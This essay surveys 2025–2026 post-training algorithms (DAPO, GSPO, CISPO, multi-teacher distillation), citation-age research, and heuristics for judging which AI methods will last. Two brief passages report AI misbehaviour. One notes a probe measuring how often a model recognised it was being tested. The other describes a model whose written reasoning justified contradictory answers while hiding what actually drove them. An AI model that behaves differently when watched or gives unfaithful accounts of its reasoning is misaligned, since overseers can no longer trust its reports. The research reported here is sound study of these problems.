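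The policy's responses to the same question soon became nearly identical. The group blamed the upper limit of PPO's clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 would reach the limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains it. Likely tokens can therefore keep gaining while unlikely ones stay rare. The group raised ε to 0.28 for the upper limit and kept it at 0.2 for the lower one.

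The team's algorithm, DAPO, also addresses groups of responses that provide no signal. As the policy improves, it answers more questions correctly every time, so fewer questions in each batch contribute to training. DAPO discards every question whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and samples more questions until the batch is full.

Another change gave every token equal weight, which removes the length bias in a different way from Dr. GRPO. The remaining changes dealt with responses cut off by the length limit. The usual penalty for these responses can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, so the group first excluded them from the loss. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows gradually, reaching 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 1 at 20,480.

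*DAPO* gives the AIME score after each addition:

| Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Exclude unfinished responses | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize excess length gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Discard uninformative groups | 50 |

The final score was higher than DeepSeek's and took half as many training steps. Each row includes the changes above it, so the gain measured for each change might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

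DAPO's filter can discard hard problems that the policy sometimes solves. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all 16 responses fail (0.99¹⁶) and the algorithm discards the problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the filter for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes adapting the number of responses to each problem, an approach that is compatible with filtering.

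### One ratio for a whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) and Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) changed how GRPO uses probability ratios. Both came from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In these models, a single token's ratio can change erratically between updates.

Suppose a response with a positive advantage has three tokens with ratios of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, and the upper limit is 1.2. GRPO clips the third token, so it contributes nothing to the update. That may be a mistake if the token is rare and begins an important step in the reasoning.

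GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In this example the mean is (1.0 × 1.0 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 1.14, which is below the limit of 1.2, so all three tokens count. If it were above the limit, none of them would count. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit, however different its parts are.

CISPO keeps a ratio for each token but caps it, so the third token gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5 and still affects the update. Lambert thinks GSPO and CISPO may help most with very large models, and notes that researchers have studied them less in small academic experiments, where they also seem to help less.

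### How much the algorithm matters

The scores in *DAPO* suggest that data and rewards mattered more than the update formula. Of the 20 points gained, 8 came from choosing which questions to train on and 9 from handling overlong responses differently. Changing the clipping and token weighting added the other 3, though *DAPO* also credits the new weighting with making training more stable.

The starting model can matter as much. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen maths model with three different prompt formats. The formats greatly changed its initial accuracy, but with suitable training questions every version reached about 40%. With Qwen's own format, training on grade-school problems gave the best result and nearly doubled accuracy on harder tests. This suggests training brought out skills the model already had. A small Llama model gained very little from the same algorithm until the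 researchers trained it further on mathematical text.

Other tests removed parts of the algorithms. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without its ratio as a weight on a mixture-of-experts model, keeping the clip in both versions. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper concluded that GSPO probably works because of the clip, although this test covered only one model and one set of maths problems.

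These details matter only when the model is updated more than once on each batch. The DAPO researchers made 16 updates per batch, which let the ratios move away from 1. With a single update, as in DeepSeek's first experiment, the ratios stay at 1, so GRPO's, GSPO's and CISPO's clips all have the same effect.

In practice they remain, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.13, the ratio is 1.3 before any learning has taken place, which someone who knows only the formulas would not expect. Lambert describes capping such ratios as crucial for stability in current systems.

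None of these studies compares all the algorithms at the scale of a commercial model, so they don't show that the choice never matters. But the algorithms' names have stayed in use fairly long. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) still uses GRPO, DAPO and GSPO as its baselines and trains on the problems released with DAPO. Its new method adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO. Someone who had learned DAPO in March 2025 could have followed the paper with little preparation.

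### Learning from specialists

The larger change in 2026 concerned how developers combine skills. Training one model on maths, programming and agent tasks at the same time can improve one skill at the expense of another. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash report proposed multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD, in January 2026. It has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples of many kinds.
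2. They make several copies and train each one in a single domain, mostly with reinforcement learning. These specialists become the teachers.
3. The student, another copy of the fine-tuned model, answers prompts from every domain. The teacher for each domain scores the student's responses token by token.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had already described distillation in 2015, as training a small network to match a larger one's probabilities. For language models, the usual version trained the student on text that the teacher had written. Because that text did not contain the student's own mistakes, the student was not trained to recover from them. MiniLLM and a method by Agarwal and colleagues, both first posted in June 2023, had the student write the text and the teacher score it. MOPD extended this from one teacher to several. Citation dates obscure this history too, since a June 2026 paper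 on MOPD cites MiniLLM under 2026.

The usual objective is the reverse KL at each token:

Σ student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

The sum runs over possible next tokens. Forward KL swaps the student and the teacher in the formula, and the two measures can rank students differently. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One student gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while another gives each a third. Reverse KL is lower for the first student (0.58 versus 0.68), which puts almost all its probability on one of the teacher's two likely tokens. Forward KL is lower for the second (0.32 versus 1.24), which covers both likely tokens but also picks the unlikely one a third of the time.

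In practice, developers can estimate the reverse KL from the sampled token alone, which gives each token an advantage of:

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. Because each token gets its own score, the student gets much more information from one response than it would with GRPO, which would give every token in a wrong response the same −0.58. Existing PPO or GRPO code needs only a change to the advantage. Xiaomi's version adds a weighted GRPO-style advantage for the final outcome, which lets the student gain from answers better than its teacher's.

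### Evidence for MOPD

In Xiaomi's report, the student matched or beat the best teacher for the task on 8 of the 12 benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 45.4, below the teacher's 51.7. Its score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the method with alternatives on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using maths, instruction following and software engineering. They scaled the results so that 0 is the starting model and 1 is the specialist in each domain:

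| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' changes to the parameters | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

MOPD's lead over joint training is modest, and its developers ran the comparison. On the 2025 AIME, joint training scored higher, 52.7 to 51.5. Training on one domain after another did worst in maths, where accuracy fell while the model was learning software engineering.

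Ma and colleagues also report that in instruction following and software engineering, MOPD approached the teachers' level after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. The MOPD figure excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 samples used to train each teacher, so MOPD needs fewer samples only for a group that already has the specialists.

The teachers' origin mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger model much better at maths, the student's score on the 2025 AIME was 45.6 instead of 51.5, about where it had started. With a loss computed over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell to 0.9. The larger model's probabilities were further from the student's from the beginning, with a KL of 0.19 per token compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. A newcomer who chose the strongest available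 teacher would have ruined the run.

MOPD is appealing partly because separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings. A failed run in one domain does not force the others to restart. Developers can also repeat the process. When Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction specialists from the finished student and distilled them again, the average score rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

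### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Lambert and Timbers judged that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three before it. Their survey supplies all the recipes below except the last, which comes from *Motif 3* (2026):

| Model | Date | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists, supervised fine-tuning on their responses, one joint GRPO run |
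| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | About six specialists, MOPD |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning on text, joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, MOPD |
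| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | More than ten specialists, two rounds of MOPD |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialist runs, supervised fine-tuning on their responses, a final run of reinforcement learning |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | Six specialists trained with GRPO, MOPD |

DeepSeek used four post-training recipes in 16 months. It used plain GRPO after supervised fine-tuning for V3 in December 2024, the four-stage recipe for R1 a month later, specialists with ordinary distillation for V3.2, and MOPD for V4. Each recipe kept something from the previous one, and V3.2's already included the specialist training that V4's needed.

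Olmo 3 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 show that MOPD had not displaced all other methods. It is also unclear which recipes count as MOPD. Lambert and Timbers list GLM-5 among the recipes without it, while *MOPD-Router* (2026) counts GLM-5 as an adopter. They may disagree because GLM-5's last stage includes distillation from earlier stages but does not follow the three-stage procedure that Xiaomi described. *MOPD-Router* also lists Kimi K3 as an adopter, so Kimi's developer seems to have adopted the method within months of releasing K2.5 without it.

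By November 2026, researchers were adjusting MOPD much as they had adjusted GRPO the year before. Many of the changes concern which tokens researchers use to compare the student and teacher models. Motif 3 used only the sampled token and left out rewards for correct answers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) compares the models over the whole vocabulary, which is exact but needs more memory and data transfer. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) describes a compromise that uses only the teacher's most likely tokens.

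That compromise needs a correction, which Ma and colleagues had worked out in June. Suppose the teacher gives one of these tokens a probability of 0.5. The token's term in the reverse KL, taken alone, is smallest when the student gives it about 0.18, so training would push the student away from the teacher. Adding the teacher's probability to the term and subtracting the student's moves the minimum to 0.5.

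Other papers revisited more basic choices. *Micius-Flash* (2026) used four teachers and forward KL. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) questions the objective in its title. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) offers a way to check a teacher in advance by measuring how often the teacher and student favour the same next tokens in text the student has written. Low overlap suggests the teacher may cause the trouble that Ma and colleagues had with the larger Qwen model.

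### What the recipes leave out

This evidence all comes from developers who publish their methods. Lambert and Timbers' recipes for 2026 include none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unknown whether these companies use MOPD or something similar. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the whole field has moved to MOPD.

Published recipes also differ in how complete they are. The DAPO group released its code and data, so other researchers can rerun the training. Many model reports give the stages and the main formulas but not the data or every setting. The gap between 30% and 47% on the AIME shows how much can be missing from such a report, even when it names the algorithm and gives its formula.

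## How fast knowledge in the field ages, and what that costs a newcomer

Researchers can estimate how fast a field's knowledge ages from the age of the works its papers cite. A 2024 paper that cites one work from 2022 and one from 2014 has a mean citation age of six years. The main such studies cover natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and AI more broadly. Interpretability and post-training are smaller and newer, so the figures apply to them only roughly.

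### The age of references

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) collected the references of 71,568 NLP papers. The mean citation age was about six years, and about 62% of the cited papers had appeared within the five years before the citing paper. Papers cited work from the previous year most often. Beyond that peak, citations halved with about every four additional years of age. The share of citations to papers at least ten years old reached about 30% in 2014, then dropped to about 17.5% by 2021.

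Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, studied about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In the four AI fields, the mean citation age fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. An outlier exaggerates this drop, because the mean in the category for general AI papers was 17.6 years in 2013 but 12.2 a year later. Without that category, the average still fell from 10.5 years to 6.6. In NLP, the mean fell from 10.9 years to 6.2 and the median from 7.5 to 3.

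In the branch of mathematics that Nguyen and Eger included, the mean citation age rose from 14.9 to 17.2 years over the same period. In AI, it had nearly stopped falling by 2020.

### Neglect or growth

Singh and colleagues worry that NLP researchers are forgetting good older work, a problem they call citational amnesia. They acknowledge that they can't measure this directly, because an expert would have to judge which older papers were good, relevant and missing from the citations.

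Nguyen and Eger think the field's growth explains the change. The number of NLP preprints in their data rose from 219 in 2013 to 7,133 in 2022. Growth can lower the mean citation age even if nobody avoids old papers. If researchers picked references at random from everything published in the previous ten years, the mean age would be 5.5 years in a field with constant yearly output and 2 years in one whose output doubled every year.

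In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled papers published between 1980 and 2023 in 20 fields and found that many fields had started citing old work less. By their count, NLP's citation age had fallen 12.8% from its peak, or 10.4% after they adjusted for the number of papers. They concluded that growth in the number of papers was not the main cause of the decline.

The adjustment for growth is doubtful because it divides the mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its mean citation age falls from 12 years to 10. The unadjusted fall is 17%, but the adjusted fall is 37.5% because the divisor grows with the field. A correction for growth should make the fall smaller, so the 10.4% figure is hard to interpret.

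Wahle and colleagues have a better argument, based on computer science as a whole, that growth in the number of papers does not always make references younger. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of papers and the citation age mostly rose together, with a correlation of 0.62. In the following decade they moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54, so something else must have changed around 2010. Wahle and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including preprint servers, which make new papers available immediately, and reviewers who favour recent references.

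Individual cases can show that researchers neglect useful work, even though averages cannot settle whether they do. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes one such case from post-training. Reward models do much the same job as the automatic metrics long used to evaluate translations and summaries, yet fewer than 10% of the papers cited in either area come from the other. Gehrmann tried a small metric from 2022 on a test in which reward models pick the better of two translations. The test's developers had not tried it. On translations from English into Chinese, the metric was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. On translations from Chinese into English, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The metric was not a general replacement, but the developers should have included it as a baseline.

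Gehrmann based the citation figures on up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. In reward-model papers, almost 40% of references were to papers on the same subject, compared with 15–20% in metrics papers. He classified the cited papers by keywords such as "reward" and "metric" in their titles and abstracts, so these shares are approximate.

### What citations miss

Citation age is only a proxy for how fast knowledge loses its value. In library science, literature becomes obsolescent when people use or cite it less. *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (2022) points out that this does not make the literature less valuable as a source of knowledge. For example, researchers use the dot product constantly but rarely cite a source for it. In *The Aging of Scientific Literature*, Griffith, Servi and colleagues add that the same journal can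 age quickly for one community of readers and slowly for another.

Different kinds of knowledge also seem to age at different rates. Wahle and colleagues found that the mathematics and linguistics work cited in NLP papers is about 13 years old on average, while the engineering work is about four. Old work can also return to use. They give the example of the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that became prominent only once computers were fast enough for it.

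*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traces 62 language models through 108,514 citing papers, separating papers that used a model as a research tool from those that only mentioned it. Use peaked about 4 years after release for models released in 2019, but after 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and this shrank by 23% with each later year of release.

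The newest models may make this trend look steeper than it is. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could only show an early peak, and the study left out models whose use was still rising. Trišović reports that the trend weakened somewhat but remained strong when she required longer observation periods.

She concludes that specializing in any one model is "a depreciating investment". This is only partly true of methods. Someone who can train a sparse autoencoder on one model can train another on its successor, but the first autoencoder and its feature labels describe only the old model.

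### Skills that lose their value

Economists study the same problem through wages. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, describe work experience as a race between learning on the job and existing knowledge becoming obsolete. Experience raises wages less in jobs that change quickly than in jobs that change slowly, because much of what workers learn each year replaces outdated knowledge instead of adding to what they know.

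Deming and Noray compared about 23 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 to measure how the skills employers asked for had changed. They counted a common skill as old if employers had stopped asking for it or asked for it at most a fifth as often. Skills changed fastest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large earnings advantage that shrank quickly. In an earlier version of the study, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, they estimated that the return to applied STEM degrees fell by more than 50% in the first decade of work.

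Many of these graduates also left STEM work. People who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely than others to work in STEM at 24, but no more likely by 40. In Deming and Noray's model, fast learners gain more in careers where their learning accumulates.

The mechanism probably applies to researchers, since a post-training specialist also has to replace old methods with new ones, but the rates may not apply. Employers can stop naming a skill in job advertisements because they take it for granted, much as researchers stop citing familiar results. Wages are also a poor measure of how fast a professor's knowledge ages, because a professor can keep the same post after changing subjects. For academics, Deming and Noray mention an older study, by McDowell in 1982, which found that citations to work in physics and chemistry decayed faster than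 those in history and English.

Academics may be better placed than most to keep up. *The obsolescence of skill* (2002), a study of American wages, found that more educated people lost skills faster but also acquired them faster. It did not examine people who moved between research fields.

### 1,000 hours of study

This example uses assumed half-lives to illustrate how much the choice of what to learn could matter. Suppose knowledge of mathematics loses half its value in 20 years, concepts in 6, and methods and software in 1. Two newcomers each study for 1,000 hours and then stop for two years.

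| What they study | Half-life | First newcomer | Left after 2 years | Second newcomer | Left after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 years | 400 hours | 373 | 200 hours | 187 |
| Concepts | 6 years | 300 hours | 238 | 0 hours | 0 |
| Methods and software | 1 year | 300 hours | 75 | 800 hours | 200 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **686** | **1,000** | **387** |

The first newcomer keeps about 300 more hours' worth of knowledge than the second. Most of the difference comes from assuming that knowledge of methods and software has a one-year half-life. That may be too short, since methods such as GRPO reuse parts of earlier ones. With a three-year half-life, the totals become 800 and 691 hours.

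The example also leaves out how newcomers use what they know. The second newcomer knows more current methods at the start and might finish a first experiment sooner. If that experiment leads to a paper or a collaboration, its benefits may outlast the methods. The example doesn't include knowledge of which published claims still stand either, and this is the layer that outsiders are most likely to lack.

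### Review and project times

Academic schedules make this problem worse. Heap and colleagues posted their paper on autoencoders and random networks in January 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic had published attribution graphs and Google DeepMind's team had lowered the priority of research on autoencoders. The paper had also changed, and its title went from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title shifts the criticism from the autoencoders to the scores researchers use to judge them, so someone who had read only the first version could have remembered a different claim.

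The table compares this delay with some intervals from the two successions:

| Interval | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| From the Jacobian lens to the J++ lens | 3 months |
| From GRPO to DAPO | 13 months |
| From the posting of Heap and colleagues' paper to its conference publication | 15 months |
| From Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders to DeepMind's change of priorities | 18 months |
| From the publication of DPO to its use in Olmo 3 | 31 months |
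| A four-year research project | 48 months |

A newcomer who waits for reviewed versions will often learn about a method after researchers have changed it. But the intervals do not all measure the same thing. DPO was still in use at the end of its 31 months, and DAPO modified GRPO without making it useless. A four-year project to improve one method is at much greater risk than one that uses whatever method is current to study a longer-lasting question.

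Delays also affect which models a study tests. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. In journal articles, the newest model tested had been available for a median of 395 days at publication, compared with 56 days in preprints. One article came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old, so quick publication alone does not solve the problem. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model had a public successor by publication, and only three studies clearly repeated any tests on a newer model.

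Iacono chose the studies himself and does not claim they are representative. He also distinguishes the age of the evidence from the age of the claim. An old accuracy score remains true of the model that produced it, but one new release can make a ranking of current models wrong. Findings about how students or doctors use these systems may last longer, although they also depend partly on what the systems can do.

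### One outsider's glossary

In September 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published the lay overview of interpretability techniques mentioned earlier on his site, Astral Codex Ten. He calls it a log for his own reference and finds the field more intimidating than ever because of its jargon. He loosely based its structure on another writer's list, which followed Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. This gave him a selection of techniques that one company had found useful, so he did not have to search the whole literature.

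The glossary starts with linear probes, which Alexander calls the dumbest possible technique. He also calls them a workhorse, since Anthropic used one to estimate how often Mythos recognized that it was being tested. A reader who had learned about probes years earlier could have followed this entry easily.

Alexander's summary of the field's history went out of date faster. He writes that researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept and quickly learned that none existed. About a month later, Cammarata argued that most neurons do have one main job. Other researchers dispute Cammarata's definition, so Alexander's claim may turn out to be right, but a newcomer would have been wrong to repeat it as settled knowledge in late October.

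This is one account, by someone who wanted to understand the field, and an academic who wants to publish in it needs to know much more. Still, Alexander struggled partly with the field's vocabulary and recent history, and a strong background in mathematics would not have helped with those.

### What established researchers lose

Turnover also makes established researchers' knowledge less valuable, which reduces their lead over newcomers. Suppose an established researcher spends 500 hours a year learning methods with a half-life of one year. Their knowledge eventually levels off at about 720 hours' worth, when they lose as much each year as they learn. A newcomer studying at the same pace reaches half of that level after one year and three quarters after two. If the half-life were 20 years, as assumed for mathematics, the newcomer would need 20 years to reach half of the eventual level.

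Rapid turnover of techniques favours academics from quantitative fields. A statistician already has much of the knowledge that takes longest to build up, and mainly lacks knowledge of current techniques, which established researchers also have to keep replacing. Established researchers have also put a lot of work into methods that might not prove useful, as DeepMind's team did with autoencoders.

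But the argument assumes that the newcomer has as much time as a full-time researcher. An academic who teaches and supervises might have 100 hours a year for new methods. On the same assumptions, their knowledge would level off at about 144 hours' worth, a fifth of the full-time researcher's, no matter how long they continued. A late start therefore matters less than the time available each year. The calculation also leaves out what established researchers keep from failed projects, such as colleagues, working code and a sense of which results to distrust.

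### Help from AI

AI assistance could make relearning faster. If it halved the time needed to relearn methods and software, the first newcomer in the earlier example would need about 201 hours to recover what they had lost, and the second about 313. The gap between them would shrink from 300 hours to 112, which would weaken the case for putting mathematics and concepts first.

Some evidence supports this. A coding agent reproduced the Jacobian lens fairly well from the paper, as described earlier. Outside machine learning, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three AI tools on 102 articles related to the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. All three cited the four essential articles. Claude also cited all 14 articles that the study classed as informative, while Google's NotebookLM cited 12 and OpenAI's Codex cited 9.

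Codex cited seven of the eight informative articles from before 2020 but only two of the six later ones. Claude cited all 14 informative articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles overall, so its review gave a reader less guidance on where to begin.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also found that AI systems do worse with recent work. Details such as authors, titles and dates in the references they wrote were correct 92.7% of the time for popular papers from 2010 to 2022, but only 65.0% of the time for papers from 2025 and 2026. A system that gets a date wrong may still explain the paper correctly.

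*Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that language models tend to cite older work than human authors do, even when it counted only papers from before 2024, which the models should have known. The gap was largest for citations that contrast one result with another, reaching about three years for GPT-5.1 and two other models in one comparison. Such citations show who has challenged a claim, so a newcomer who relied on such a model could learn a method quickly and still miss the paper that cast doubt on it.

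Iacono's caution about old models applies here too. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 two months before *Citing Less Critically* appeared, and newer systems may do better. If they do, established researchers could also use them to produce new methods faster. Newcomers would then have more to relearn, even if each method took them less time.

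## How to tell a lasting concept from a passing method

In *Learning to Learn*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (2004) told engineering students that half of what they had learned would be technically obsolete in 15 years. His example was the transistor replacing the vacuum tube. He advised them to concentrate on fundamentals, which they could identify by checking whether an idea has lasted a long time and whether people can derive the rest of the field from it.

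Neither sign helps much in judging a two-year-old method, and interpretability has no agreed principles from which the rest of the field follows. A newcomer can instead ask five narrower questions, though each is sometimes misleading.

### Does the successor need the idea?

One way to test whether a concept is lasting is to try writing down a newer method without it. GRPO's formula requires an advantage and a probability ratio, but not a value model. Similarly, Lambert writes the update shared by the whole family of policy-gradient algorithms as Ψ × ∇ log π. He lists six choices for the score Ψ, which Schulman and colleagues set out in 2015, ranging from the total reward to the advantage. Anyone who knows this expression can place a new algorithm by checking what it uses for Ψ.

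A component can also remain in a formula without having any effect. DeepSeek's first experiment with GRPO made only one update per batch, so the clip that GRPO kept from PPO was never triggered. The question also can't be answered for methods too new to have a successor, and those are the ones newcomers most need help judging.

### Does it come from outside the field?

The Bradley–Terry formula and REINFORCE are decades older than the post-training of language models. Sparse autoencoders adapt dictionary learning, which researchers used on images and other signals long before applying it to language models. These ideas had already worked on unrelated problems, so their success can't depend entirely on a quirk of current models.

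A long history doesn't make an idea suitable for a new task. Sparse autoencoders draw on decades of theory, yet ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests. The Bradley–Terry formula is also decades old, but it works poorly when annotators always agree, which is why IPO exists.

### Has it beaten a simple baseline for people who did not invent it?

Inventors know their own method best and can easily spend more time tuning it than tuning its rivals. Outsiders may also try cases the inventors did not consider.

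In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described a well-known paper from David Bau's group on editing a model's factual knowledge. The researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, it gave train directions to Rome, which looked like a real change in what the model knew. Later work found that if a prompt said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda attributes this to the edit adding a very strong new association without deleting the old one. He still considers the paper valuable, but it did not show that researchers could remove a fact, which matters if the fact is dangerous.

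Outsiders can also fail because they lack experience. In Xu and colleagues' coding tests, PPO made a model worse until they tuned the algorithm carefully.

Negative results can be disputed too. *AxBench* found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) is a web page about a comic song on the dispute. The song is by an adviser to two of the benchmark's developers. The page mentions a reply paper whose title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The title alone doesn't show that the claim is true, but a newcomer who knew only the 2025 result would have thought the question was closed.

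### Will the problem outlast today's models and hardware?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post on pragmatic interpretability quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. A method may lose its appeal if new hardware makes the problem it solved less acute. For example, DPO saves memory, which matters less to a group that gets larger processors, but the group still needs to train its policy on the kinds of response the policy produces.

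People can easily misjudge which problems will last. Verifiable rewards have let many developers turn off the KL penalty for reasoning tasks. In 2023, a developer could reasonably have assumed that every reward would come from an imperfect reward model and that the penalty would always be necessary.

Reasoning models also changed how researchers investigate odd behaviour, because these models write out intermediate steps that people can read. Nanda told Wiblin that having this readable reasoning was extraordinarily convenient but fragile. In one study he worked on, a model sometimes said yes when asked whether magnesium had a larger atomic number than aluminium, and also said yes when asked the reverse. Its written reasoning justified each answer without mentioning the effect of the order of the two elements. Researchers therefore still had to find out why a model gave an answer, but reading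 its reasoning gave them a much easier first step.

### Could the claim prove false?

Definitions and theorems can become irrelevant, but new experiments can't refute them. The formula that connects a policy to its implied reward in DPO is as correct now as it was in 2023. The claim that DPO trains better models than PPO, however, is empirical, and whether it holds depends on the data, the task and the tuning.

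A correct theorem can still mislead someone who forgets its assumptions. For example, Xu and colleagues showed that a policy can minimize the DPO loss while mostly producing a response that nobody judged. An empirical finding may be more useful than a theorem if many groups have confirmed it under different conditions.

### The tests in January 2024

January 2024 is a good date for trying out these questions. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder paper was three months old, DPO was eight months old, and GRPO would be published a month later. The table uses only evidence a newcomer could have found then.

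| Idea | Did a successor need it? | Source outside the field? | Better than a baseline for others? | Lasting problem? | What kind of claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Yes | Yes, linear classifiers | Few simpler rivals | Yes | A procedure |
| Sparse autoencoders | No successor yet | Yes, dictionary learning | No independent test | Yes | Empirical |
| PPO | Only its objective | Yes, games and robotics | Mixed | Yes | Empirical |
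| DPO | Yes, IPO | Yes, Bradley–Terry | No test against well-tuned PPO | Partly | A derivation and an empirical claim |
| Superposition | Yes, as a motive for sparse autoencoders | Yes, high-dimensional geometry | Some support in language models | Yes | Possible in theory, uncertain in practice |

Linear probes would have been an easy choice to learn in depth. They were seven years old, worked on image and language models, and needed only standard statistics. The main warning against reading too much into a good score was also available. In December 2026, probes are still the usual first choice for detecting a known property. Nanda, a leading researcher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which suggests he had once thought less of them.

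A newcomer to sparse autoencoders would have done well to learn the idea of a sparse dictionary but wait for an independent comparison before relying on the method. Researchers changed the encoder several times in 2024, and comparisons in 2025 lowered the method's standing, though it was still used for exploration.

The same advice could have led a newcomer to miss an opportunity. Academic groups could already afford to train small autoencoders, and many basic questions were still open. Google DeepMind later observed that newer topics tend to have more easy discoveries left. Someone who began in January 2024 could have contributed to that year's improvements, even though researchers would soon replace most of them.

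**PPO** would have looked weaker than it turned out to be. Meta had used it for Llama 2, but the DPO paper had reported slightly better results without it, and DPO needed neither the clip nor the value model. A newcomer would have learned policy gradients and the KL penalty and left clipping for later. GRPO appeared a month later and kept the clip, and much of the work on GRPO in 2025 concerned the clip's limits. The mistake would have been easy to correct, because clipping is a short addition for someone who understands policy gradients.

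It made sense to learn the derivation of **DPO** but treat the algorithm as replaceable. By the end of 2023, other groups had used DPO in successful models but had not shown that it beat well-tuned PPO. That advice also held up. Olmo 3 still used DPO in December 2025, although reinforcement learning had become more important for reasoning.

Applying the questions to **superposition** would have led a reader to learn the concept and treat the claim as provisional. That advice still applies, but it would have been right whether or not later evidence supported the claim, so it provides little evidence that the questions work.

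These questions can help someone judge an idea they have already heard of, but not predict which ideas will matter next. They would not have led a newcomer to verifiable rewards or GRPO, for example.

### The danger of hindsight

The backtest looks better than it should because the five questions come from the same history as the five cases. Anyone who knows that probes survived can think of a test that probes would have passed. Many of the table's entries also required judgement. In January 2024, for example, an enthusiast might have counted the similar results from Cunningham and colleagues and from Bricken and colleagues as independent confirmation of sparse autoencoders.

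Five cases are also too few, since someone who labelled each idea "lasting" or "passing" by tossing a coin would get at least four right 19% of the time. All five ideas were well known by 2024. A fairer trial would include proposals that few people remember, such as ghost grads, which Anthropic's team suggested in January 2024. Ghost grads addressed a problem specific to training sparse autoencoders and had no independent support, so someone applying the questions would have had reason not to invest in them, though this example is also easier to pick in hindsight.

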